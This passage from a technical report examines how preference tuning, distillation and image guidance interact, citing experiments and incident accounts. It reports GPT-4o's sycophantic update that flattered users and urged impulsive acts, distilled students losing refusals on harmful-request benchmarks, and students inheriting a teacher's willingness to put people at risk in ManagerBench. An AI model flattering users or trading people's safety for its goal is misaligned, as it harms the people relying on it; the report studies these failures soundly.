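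A mix-up between two versions of the scorer could explain the low figure. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) lists the same tuned model at 28.42 on HPSv2 and 31.15 on HPSv2.1. Wang and colleagues copied some other baselines from *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024), which seems to use HPSv2.1. That paper lists its own SDXL model at 31.80, while *Diffusion-NPO* lists the same model at 28.58.

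| Model | HPSv2 without NPO | With NPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untuned | 26.84 | 27.36 | 0.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DPO (main table) | 25.05 | 27.60 | 2.55 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DPO (appendix baseline) | 27.19 | 27.60 | 0.41 |
| SDXL, untuned | 27.89 | 28.11 | 0.22 |
| SDXL, DPO | 28.58 | 28.78 | 0.20 |

The more credible gains are small but fairly consistent. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 scored the NPO image higher for 76.6% of prompts. In a small study with 750 votes, the 15 volunteers also tended to prefer NPO's detail, colour and lighting.

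NPO helps untuned models at least as much as tuned ones, which is hard to explain if it mainly repairs damage from preference tuning. Wang and colleagues also trained with DPO for between 2,000 and 20,000 steps and added the same NPO weights each time. If tuning steadily weakened guidance, the benefit of NPO should have grown, but its PickScore gain stayed between 0.40 and 0.47. Its HPSv2 gain stayed near 0.3 for most of the run and reached 0.41 only at the end, when the DPO model's own score was falling. These results are better evidence that ordinary tuning misses a chance to improve guidance than that it weakens guidance.

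*Self-NPO* supports this reading. It trains the empty-prompt estimate on images that the model has only partly generated, without preference labels. This raised the HPSv2.1 score of untuned SDXL from 28.04 to 28.24 and that of the DPO version from 29.76 to 29.83. Ordinary NPO scored higher, at 28.98 and 30.48. An empty-prompt estimate that is somewhat worse at making images can apparently help, though less than one trained on actual dislikes.

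### When the old guidance setting no longer fits

The evidence of a regression is stronger for models whose tuning widens the gap between the two estimates. *AgentComp* (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 on comparisons between images, using a method that doesn't train the empty-prompt estimate. As training continued, the same guidance setting had a stronger effect, and high settings produced oversaturated, lower-quality images. After 6,000 training steps, a guidance scale of 2 worked best among the scales tested on a benchmark for combining objects and attributes correctly. A service that kept its old, higher setting would have got worse images from a better model, and could have fixed this by lowering the setting.

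Oversaturation alone doesn't prove that guidance is at fault. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) shows Diffusion-DPO drifting towards saturated or distorted images during long training, and attributes this to the training objective. DPO can keep widening the gap between the model's errors on preferred and rejected images even as its error on the preferred ones grows. *AgentComp* provides better evidence that guidance is at fault because it varied the guidance setting at several points in training with the same random seed.

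The mismatch can build up when a developer alternates between generating images and training on them. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes such a failure in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers generated images with guidance, kept the highest-scoring ones and trained only the prompted estimate on them. Performance deteriorated rapidly after the first round. They suspected that the guidance weight became "miscalibrated each time the model is updated", so each round produced worse images for the next round of training.

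A simplified calculation shows how fast this could happen. Suppose training teaches the prompted estimate to reproduce the guided estimate exactly and leaves the empty-prompt estimate alone. The new gap between them is

$$\tilde{\epsilon}-\epsilon(z)=(1+w)\bigl(\epsilon(z,c)-\epsilon(z)\bigr)$$

At the researchers' guidance scale of 5, the gap would be 5 times as large after one round and 25 times after two. In practice, the model learns only part of this increase in each round, but the sampler still applies guidance to images that already include its effect.

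*Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) repeatedly trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its own guided images, giving every image the same reward so that there was no preference to learn. Runs with guidance scales of 2 and 4 still broke down after a few hundred rounds. Preference tuning can trigger this problem, but repeated training on guided images seems to be the more basic cause.

The solution in the 2023 paper was to hold the guidance weight constant and train the combined estimate instead of the prompted one. This made no difference after one round but was essential in later rounds. It also ties the model to that weight, because training the combined estimate doesn't determine the prompted and unprompted estimates separately.

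Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance in On-Policy Diffusion Distillation*, examined this weakness in models that learn from a guided teacher. At a guidance scale of 2, an error of 1 in the prompted estimate cancels an error of 2 in the empty-prompt estimate, but the same errors combine to 1 at a scale of 1 and to −2 at a scale of 4. When the teacher's empty-prompt estimate could use a reference image that the student never saw, training reduced one error and increased the other. The student then drifted from the teacher at scales it hadn't trained on, most visibly at a scale of 1.

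Ordinary text-to-image training was much safer. When teacher and student received the same empty prompt, both errors fell, and the student stayed close to its teacher on a text-drawing test at every scale. For the harder case, Li and colleagues matched the prompted estimate and the gap separately, so the errors could no longer cancel. Testing only at the usual guidance setting would miss errors that cancel each other.

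### When fine-tuning damages the empty-prompt estimate

Fine-tuning for a new task can harm guidance more directly, as in the Versatile Diffusion example at the start. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues attribute the damage to how little training the model gets on the empty-prompt estimate. Developers typically remove the prompt from only 5 to 20% of the examples, and the dataset is often small.

Borrowing the estimate from another model also worked for Zero-1-to-3, which redraws an object from a new camera angle. Using Stable Diffusion 2.1 raised PSNR, a measure of accuracy, from 16.65 to 17.80, while using version 1.4, the ancestor of Zero-1-to-3, raised it only to 17.51. For Versatile Diffusion, PixArt-α worked even better than version 1.4, despite having a different architecture. Using a good general image model therefore matters more than using the fine-tuned model's ancestor.

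Phunyaphibarn and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on three sets of photographs. Borrowing the original model's empty-prompt estimate improved FID from 17.12 to 14.51 on the scene photographs and from 18.31 to 17.67 on the food photographs. On the third set, which was less than a tenth the size of the others, FID worsened negligibly, from 24.05 to 24.15. They suggest that training was long enough to cover this smaller dataset even though empty prompts were rare. Adapters such as ControlNet, which add parts to an existing model, caused less damage, so borrowing helped them less.

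At first sight this contradicts *Diffusion-NPO*, which gets better images by making the empty-prompt estimate worse. The general formula resolves the conflict. If the prompted estimate has a flaw f and the empty-prompt estimate has the same flaw slightly more strongly, at 1.15f, the guided estimate at w = 6.5 contains

$$7.5f-6.5\times1.15f\approx0.03f$$

The subtraction almost removes the flaw. But if the empty-prompt estimate has a different flaw g, guidance subtracts 6.5g from the image. A worse empty-prompt estimate therefore helps only if its flaws resemble those of the prompted estimate. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues make a similar point about autoguidance, a method that guides a model with an under-trained version of itself.

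Wang and colleagues effectively applied the same repair to preference-tuned models when they tested using the empty-prompt estimate from the untuned model. This lowered HPSv2 scores on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The result is the most direct evidence that DPO hadn't damaged these models' guidance in the way task fine-tuning damaged the others. It isn't conclusive, because restoring the original estimate also amplifies the preference shift by a factor of 7.5, which could hide a benefit from the repair.

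### Using the preference itself as guidance

The strength of the preference doesn't have to depend on the strength of the prompt. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, treat the original model as the empty-prompt estimate and a preference-tuned model as the prompted one:

$$\epsilon_{\text{PGD}}=\epsilon_{\text{original}}+w\,(\epsilon_{\text{tuned}}-\epsilon_{\text{original}})$$

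Preference-guided diffusion (PGD) scales the shift from tuning by a weight w, which the operator can change without retraining. A contrastive version, cPGD, trains one copy of the model on preferred images and another on rejected images, then adds w times the difference between their estimates to the original model's estimate.

To motivate PGD with a toy example, the researchers trained a small diffusion model on points in eight clusters, four labelled good and four bad. They then used DPO to move the points into the good clusters, but the result differed from the ideal distribution, and longer training made it collapse onto too few places. PGD reduced this overfitting by using a lightly tuned model and amplifying its shift during sampling.

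The researchers measured how often each method beat the untuned model on real images. The table shows these win rates as percentages, averaged over six scoring models and two sets of prompts.

| Starting model | Usual sampling | NPO | PGD | cPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, untuned | 50.0 | 54.1 | 70.3 | 70.8 |
| SDXL, DPO | 65.2 | 70.0 | 74.8 | 71.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, untuned | 50.0 | not listed | 63.7 | 68.8 |
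| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DPO | 63.8 | not listed | 66.1 | 71.6 |

The NPO results are a separate check on Wang and colleagues' work. NPO added 4.1 points on untuned SDXL and 4.8 on the DPO version, so the gains were again similar. However, NPO beat untuned SDXL on fewer than 40% of prompts on CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

PGD's advantage over DPO is uncertain. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, PGD applied to the untuned model scored 63.7%, almost the same as DPO's 63.8%. The DPO models came from their original developers, while Jiang and colleagues trained their own models with a learning rate about a twentieth as high, so the methods differed in training as well as sampling. Adding PGD to a model that already had DPO did improve it in both cases.

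PGD also contrasts the tuned and original models, as Wang and colleagues' unsuccessful test did, but it amplifies a much smaller shift. Scores rose until the amplification strength, w, reached about 6 and then fell, though they fell less at high values for models with fewer tuning steps. The size of the shift matters as much as w, so a developer who tunes the model again would need to choose w again. PGD also roughly doubles the time needed to generate an image.

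### Models that run without a second estimate

Some image models don't compute an empty-prompt estimate. For instance, FLUX.1-dev takes the guidance strength as an input to a single network (*Unlocking Few-Step Diffusion for Faithful Previews*, 2026). Other models learn by distillation to produce the guided result directly. Jiang and colleagues did this with cPGD, and the single model still scored best in their comparison.

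Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with guidance switched off. The method compares high-reward images with low-reward ones to find the direction from worse to better. In the ideal case, the trained model's estimate equals the old model's estimate plus a multiple of this direction. This has the same form as a guidance formula, but it is built into the network's weights. On GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects, colours and numbers, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps. A competing method that used guidance reached 0.95 after more than 5,000 steps.

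The low starting score shows how much the original model relied on guidance, and the final score shows that training can replace guidance, at least for a measurable goal. But this training may not preserve diversity. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), which also trains without guidance, found that diversity depended strongly on the penalty for moving away from the original model.

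Guidance-distilled models make only one estimate, so they avoid a mismatch between two. Later preference tuning therefore affects the image at a strength of 1, and the operator can't boost that effect by using a different model for the empty prompt. Distillation also builds in the teacher's guidance strength, which may be too high once further tuning has made the prompted estimate stronger. If the network still accepts an empty prompt, switching guidance back on could bring back the oversaturation that *AgentComp* found, because training without guidance may have left the empty-prompt estimate much weaker than the prompted one.

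## What does distillation lose or carry over when a model has been aligned?

A distilled student depends on its teacher only during training, so if the developer safety-trains the teacher afterwards, the student keeps its old behaviour until someone distils it again. Unlike a draft model, which is often a student too, an ordinary student has no target model to check its answers before they reach the user. Even after being distilled again, the student may not match the teacher, because it can miss some of what alignment taught the teacher and pick up traits nobody meant to copy.

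### Copying probabilities and copying text

Distillation on probabilities trains the student on the teacher's probability for every possible next token, usually by minimising the KL divergence of the teacher's distribution p from the student's distribution q at each position. Distillation on sampled responses trains the student to make the tokens in the teacher's answers more likely. On average both methods have the same goal, since the mean of −log q(x) over tokens x drawn from p equals the KL divergence plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student. But a sampled answer provides only one token per position. In the Linux example, a student trained on probabilities learns the chances of all three opening tokens at once, while a student trained on text needs many replies to estimate them.

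Training on probabilities requires access to the teacher's internal scores, and it assumes that even the small ones are worth copying. Training on text works with any teacher whose answers the developer can collect, but it assumes that those answers show everything the student should learn. If a behaviour appears in 1% of the teacher's responses, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it, and sampling at a temperature below 1 makes rare behaviour even rarer.

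Developers can also let the student write answers and have the teacher score them. *DISTILLM-2* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines this with ordinary distillation, training the student to give higher probability to the teacher's responses and lower probability to its own responses that are unlikely under the teacher. When Ko, Chen and colleagues replaced their Mistral-7B teacher's responses with better ones from stronger models such as Llama 3, the student got worse. They suggest that a response's probability under the teacher may matter more than its quality. A developer who retunes a teacher may therefore need to generate new responses with it, because the old ones could be unlikely under the new version.

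### Should alignment come first?

Preference tuning takes less compute on a small model, so developers often distil first and then tune the student. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that this order is a mistake because the student then serves as the reference model for its own tuning, and distillation has removed some of the rare behaviours that tuning may need to bring out.

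Suppose people like one kind of answer, and its reward is 1 point higher than that of all other answers. Under the exponential tilting formula, ideal tuning at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of that kind of answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

| Share of such answers in the reference | Share after ideal tuning | Expected number in 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | 1 |
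| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% | 0.1 |

The last column matters because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the policy produces. Cha and Cho call this the sampling trap. They also describe a learning trap, in which the KL penalty grows as the policy makes an answer much more likely than the reference model does. For DPO, their argument amounts to the premature satisfaction described in the section on reference models, except that distillation causes it instead of an earlier alignment round.

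Cha and Cho first tested the idea on points in a plane. The true distribution had eight clusters. A larger model learned six of them, and a distilled version kept three or four. Tuning then had to concentrate the model on one chosen cluster. They measured recall as the average log-probability that a model gives to points from the true distribution, and target precision as the average log-probability of the model's own points under the chosen cluster. In their four-cluster example, distillation lowered recall from −2.01 to −2.96 and target precision from −34.8 to −51.5.

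One paper compared aligning the larger model before distilling it with aligning the distilled version, using two reinforcement learning methods and DPO. Over 20 runs per setting, aligning first earned more reward and matched the target better in nearly every setting. Distilling first still did worse with more training. The paper gives the parameter that controls how strongly distillation favours common clusters as 10 in one place and 1.25 in another, so it is unclear how severe the compression was.

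The language experiment used SmolLM2, a family of small open models. Cha and Cho trained a 360-million-parameter model on text from the 1.7-billion-parameter version, then distilled it into one with 135 million parameters. Every text started from the single word "The", and the reward was higher for text to which another small model assigned higher probability. With reinforcement learning, aligning first did better on reward, target precision and recall, averaged over three runs. With DPO, aligning first did better on reward and precision, but distilling first had slightly higher recall. Cha and Cho plot these results without listing the final scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

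This is a weak test of their explanation. They made the model that supplied the reward by distilling the 360-million-parameter model at a temperature of 0.8, so it favours common text, which is what a distilled student keeps best. Aligning first also meant tuning a model nearly three times as large, which may have been easier to tune for reasons unrelated to their explanation.

Ko and colleagues showed that tuning a distilled model can work well. They applied DPO to students distilled from larger chat models and to students that had only ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows win rates (%) against GPT-3.5 Turbo, averaged over two sets of instructions. We assume that the same AI judges scored the models before and after DPO.

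| Student | Earlier training | Before DPO | After DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.0 | 30.1 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Distillation | 53.1 | 60.3 | 7.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.7 | 46.1 | 24.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Distillation | 69.3 | 76.3 | 7.0 |

The distilled students stayed far ahead, so "must" is too strong. DPO did improve them less, which could be a mild form of the trap, or it may just be harder to improve a model that already wins most comparisons. The teachers had also received instruction training before distillation, so the experiment doesn't compare the two orders directly.

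Aligning the teacher before distillation probably matters most when the desired behaviour is very rare in the student. A developer can check this by sampling from the student before tuning it. Aligning first also requires distillation data that bring out the aligned behaviour. For example, a teacher that refuses harmful requests can't demonstrate refusal in its answers to harmless ones.

### Does the student keep its own safety training?

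Many students are already aligned chat models when distillation starts. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether distillation on harmless data weakens that alignment. It uses three students of 2 to 3 billion parameters, each with a larger teacher from the same or a closely related model family. The students were trained on about 15,000 ordinary instructions with reference answers, and the training objective weighted those answers and the teacher's probabilities equally.

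Each student was trained in two formats, one with a chat template and one without. The template adds special markers that show where the user's and the assistant's turns begin. All the tests in the next table used the template. The two safety columns show the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better. Answer quality measures word overlap with reference answers.

| Student | Training format | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | Answer quality |
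|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before distillation | 26.7 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Without markers | 27.4 | 29.8 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Chat template | 30.9 | 39.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Before distillation | 16.0 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Without markers | 19.2 | 14.3 | 23.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Chat template | 51.4 | 19.6 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Before distillation | 36.3 | 17.7 | 22.5 |
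| Qwen2.5 3B | Without markers | 34.9 | 17.8 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Chat template | 41.0 | 30.8 | 29.0 |

Two other benchmarks, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, showed smaller losses of at most 5.9 and 8.3 points.

Much of this damage also occurs without distillation. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned the students on the same data with the chat template but no teacher, Gemma's SORRY-Bench figure reached 53.2% and Qwen's HarmBench figure reached 31.9%, both slightly worse than with distillation. On HarmBench, the teacher clearly added to the damage for Llama, which reached 39.8% with a teacher and 22.5% without one, and to a lesser extent for Gemma.

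Training without the markers looks much safer, but part of the loss shows up only when the student is also tested without them. On SORRY-Bench without the chat template, 41.0% of harmful requests succeeded against the Gemma student trained this way, compared with 19.9% for the original model. The figures were 57.7% and 44.9% for Qwen, and 50.6% and 35.2% for Llama. This training seems to mainly change how the model behaves without the markers, which would also explain why its answers in chat improved so little.

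The researchers also measured a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal states for harmful and harmless prompts. The cosine similarity between this direction before and after distillation was 0.97 to 0.99 for training without markers and 0.53 to 0.75 for training with the chat template, where 1 would mean no change. This fits the safety scores, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the model's behaviour in chat had hardly changed.

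In another experiment, the teacher and student used different formats. The combination of formats seems to matter most, although Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format does. Gemma's SORRY-Bench figure was 51.4% when both used the chat template, 18.3% when only the student did and 16.9% when only the teacher did. They give no answer-quality scores for the mismatched pairs, so those students may simply have learned less. Mixing the formats in the training data kept most of the gain in quality. With half the examples in each format, Gemma scored 29.6 for quality and 38.9% on SORRY-Bench.

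The loss also depends on the student and the data, and harmless data can apparently strengthen refusals as well as weaken them. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) distilled a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into three smaller ones using its answers to reasoning and knowledge questions. Compliance with harmful requests from SORRY-Bench rose from 34% to 49% for Qwen2.5-7B, but fell from 68% to 58% for Ministral-8B and from 33% to 25% for Granite-4.1-8B.

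### Can a teacher's character pass to the student unnoticed?

In their main experiment, Tang and Yen trained two versions of the Qwen3 teacher to have opposite attitudes to risk, using the same 22 one-line scenarios for both. In one scenario, a change carries a two per cent chance of injury. The harm-avoiding teacher learned to delay the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to treat two per cent as low enough to proceed.

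In ManagerBench, a model running an operation has to choose between its goal and people's safety. One scenario offers a delivery company routes that halve delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 25% of scenarios, the original model in 51% and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56%. Neither altered teacher's compliance with openly harmful requests changed significantly, so an ordinary refusal test wouldn't have distinguished them.

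The teachers then answered science and other reasoning questions unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen kept a question only if every version of the teacher, including a neutral control, had answered it correctly at least once, which left about 6,900. They trained each student on one teacher's correct answers and tested it on ManagerBench. The table shows how often the students avoided harm, in per cent.

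| Student | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

The two altered teachers were 31 points apart, and their Qwen2.5 students were 28 points apart. Two of the three students avoided harm more often after learning from the harm-accepting teacher than before distillation, so the teacher's influence is visible only when students of different teachers are compared. When Tang and Yen repeated the training with new random seeds, the gap was 19 to 23 points for Qwen2.5 and 17 to 19 for Granite.

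The choice of teacher model made a large difference. The teachers based on Mistral-Small were 27 points apart, and the gap between their students was 14 points for Qwen2.5, 6 for Ministral and less than 1 for Granite.

To find what carried the trait, Tang and Yen looked for tokens that the teacher that generated the text would have chosen but the other teacher would not. These made up about 2% of the text and were mostly ordinary words, punctuation and formatting. Leaving them out of training cut the Qwen2.5 gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points and the Granite gap from 23.5 to 9.5. Leaving out the same number of random tokens didn't have this effect.

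Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the trait either. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, students of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm more often than students of the harm-accepting teacher. The rewriters also seemed to add tendencies of their own. When the Qwen2.5 student was trained on the original teacher's answers as rewritten by Ministral, its harm avoidance ended 14.5 points below its starting level. With Granite as the rewriter, it ended 18.6 points above.

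The trait could pass to the student even without any text from the teacher. When the students wrote their own answers and the teacher only supplied probabilities for those answers, the gap was 7 points for Qwen2.5 and 9 for Granite.

Tang and Yen then tried to remove the harm-accepting trait with further training. General DPO used 5,000 pairs from a public safety dataset, and targeted DPO used 5,000 invented dilemmas similar to those in ManagerBench. The table shows how many points lower the harm-avoidance rate was for the harm-accepting teacher's student than for the original teacher's student.

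| Student | Before DPO | After general DPO | After targeted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.6 | 12.8 | 15.0 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 16.6 | 7.0 | 7.6 |

Both kinds of DPO made all the students avoid harm more often, but 88% of the gap remained after general DPO for Qwen2.5 and 42% for Granite. Refusal tests again did not show the difference. After general DPO, the Qwen2.5 student of the harm-accepting teacher complied with 4% of HarmBench requests, compared with 7% for the original teacher's student. A developer who compared only refusals would have chosen the model that was more willing to put people at risk.

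Supervised fine-tuning on responses from the same safety dataset cut harm avoidance below 8% for every student and raised compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench to at least 60%.

Tang and Yen's results show that checking answers for correctness isn't enough to keep a teacher's tendencies out of the data. But Tang and Yen created the trait deliberately, so their results don't measure how much an ordinary round of preference tuning would pass on. Reused outputs also helped spread a verbal habit among models at OpenAI, as the next section describes.

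### Carrying preference tuning into fast image and video models

Developers of image models use distillation to reduce the number of denoising steps. The student often has the same architecture as its teacher and starts from the same weights, which allows more direct transfer. In *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*, Sauer, Boesel and colleagues (2024) tuned Stable Diffusion 3 with DPO by training small add-on matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. These matrices are an offset that a developer can add to a model or remove.

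The tuned model served as the teacher, the student's starting point and the source of training images. Adding the same offset to the student again after distillation further improved its images. In a human preference study where both models generated images in a single step, the resulting model won 56% of comparisons with a student that had no DPO.

This is good evidence that preference tuning can carry over to a very fast model. It doesn't show how much the second application contributed, because the winning student had already benefited from DPO in three other ways. The method also needs a student with the same layers as the teacher, which rules out most small language models. The final four-step model, SD3-Turbo, matched the image quality of its 50-step teacher but followed prompts slightly less well, sometimes merging separate objects or ignoring a "not".

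Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Lightning*, argue that preference tuning and distillation tend to work against each other in video models. They measured the angle between the changes that the two objectives would produce during joint training. A cosine of 1 means the changes point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. The cosine was −0.14 with a reward model that scores finished frames and −0.06 with a separate reward model that scores the compressed representation in which the video model works.

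The method uses one network to extract features from the compressed video. One small output module uses these features to predict human preferences, and another uses them to tell real videos from generated ones. The video model learns to do well on both. This raised the cosine to 0.41. Part of the agreement may come from starting the second module as a copy of the first.

The original conflict between the distillation and preference changes was mild. If the two changes are equally large, a small step that combines them improves each objective at (1 + cosine) times the rate it would reach alone, which is 86% of that rate at a cosine of −0.14 and 141% at 0.41. At −0.14, the preference change would have to be more than seven times as large as the distillation change to worsen the distillation objective.

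The timing of the preference reward also mattered, so Cheng and colleagues kept its weight low until the generated videos looked fairly realistic. The table shows how versions of the open model Wan2.2 scored on VBench-I2V, which tests image-to-video generation.

| Training | Network passes per video | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 92.91 |
| Distillation without a preference reward | 4 | 90.87 |
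| Constant preference weight | 4 | 92.73 |
| Adaptive preference weight | 4 | 95.34 |

Human judges found the final model about as good as the original. They preferred the final model in 29.6% of comparisons and the original in 26.2%, and the rest were ties. Adding the same reward model to two other distillation methods also helped, by 0.8 and 0.9 points, so sharing features seems useful but not essential.

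Cheng and colleagues also claim that when tuning and distillation are separate stages, the second undoes part of the first. But their main comparisons don't include a model tuned with the same reward and then distilled, and Sauer and colleagues got good results from separate stages. Joint training also makes later updates more work, because a developer who changes the reward has to repeat the distillation, whereas a new offset can be added directly to an existing student if it still fits.

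## How have such failures reached users?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of changes that made their products worse, but none involves a draft model, a reference model or image guidance. Where training played a part, the problem came from reward signals, reused training data or the system prompt (the standing instruction a company places before every conversation).

### A new reward weakens an old one

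On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This is an example of the CACE principle within the reward, since how well the main signal restrained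 sycophancy depended on the other signals combined with it.

OpenAI usually tests such changes separately and then combines them, and in this case each had looked beneficial by itself. An invented example shows how that can mislead. Suppose a flattering answer and an honest one start out equally likely, and the combined reward is 1 point lower for the flattering one. Three planned changes would each raise the flattering answer's reward by 0.4 points. With β = 0.1, the exponential tilting formula gives these results:

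| Changes made | Reward of the flattering answer relative to the honest one | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | under 0.01% |
| One | −0.6 | 0.2% |
| Two | −0.2 | 12% |
| Three | +0.2 | 88% |

A test of any single change would find almost no flattery. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Results from its automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

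OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. People seemed to like the update. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward, so this test was unlikely to reveal that the reward was misleading. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the users in the test had responded well.

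By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from user feedback and its own monitoring. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it started a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would treat problems in areas such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

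### How the goblins spread

A stranger habit took OpenAI months to trace. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in its answers asked to have those words included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" 52%, but that the increases didn't look alarming at the time.

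With GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a bigger increase. A second analysis found that Nerdy, a personality users could choose in ChatGPT that told the model to be playful, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response, on average, with Nerdy as without it.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same training tasks with and without the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style favoured answers that mentioned them, which nobody had intended. The habit had not caused a sudden fall in a test score or jump in a training metric that would have pointed to its source.

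OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But when it tracked the words during training, mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. If creatures became twice as common in Nerdy answers, they also became about twice as common elsewhere, though from a much lower level. Under the exponential tilting formula, other prompts should have stayed the same because each prompt has its own ideal distribution, but a real network uses the same weights for every prompt.

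Reused outputs gave the habit a second way to spread. The model writes many answers during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI uses some model-written answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Once a reward has made a habit more common, more of these examples contain it. Models fine-tuned on them learn the habit as part of a good answer, including later models that never receive the original reward. This works much like distillation, with an earlier model as the teacher.

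OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did.

This is decent evidence that the reused answers carried the habit forward, but it doesn't show how much they contributed. OpenAI doesn't say what share of the examples contained the words, and it reports no comparison with a model trained without those examples. GPT-5.5's training also began before the company had found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected that model directly.

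OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, and employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins at once. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to Codex that ruled out creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The investigation also gave OpenAI's researchers new tools for auditing a model's behaviour.

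A word filter suits a habit of using particular words. It would be much less useful against the attitude to risk that passed to students in Tang and Yen's experiments, because that attitude was carried partly by ordinary words and punctuation.

### A length limit for a wordy model

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, surrounds the model with a system prompt and other software. The company adjusts these before each release because every model behaves a little differently. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write more than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says this makes the model smarter on hard problems but uses more tokens.

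One of several remedies was a new line in the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (such as requests to run a command or open a file) and to 100 words in its final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the change for several weeks, saw no regression in the evaluations it ran, and shipped it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026.

By then, Anthropic had been looking into complaints about Claude Code for more than a month. As part of that work, it removed lines from the system prompt to measure each one's effect on a broader set of evaluations than before. On one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did 3% worse with the length limit. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

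The report doesn't identify the evaluation or make clear whether the 3% is a relative drop or a difference in percentage points. One score in a broad set of tests might fall by chance, though a similar drop on two models makes that less likely. A plausible cause, though not one Anthropic offers, is that a coding agent rereads its own text at every step, so the remarks it writes between tool calls may help it keep track of a plan.

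The limit was meant to correct the new model's wordiness. Opus 4.6, an older model still in use, didn't have that problem, but it received the same instruction and lost the same 3%.

Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change to Claude Code | In effect (2026) | Models affected |
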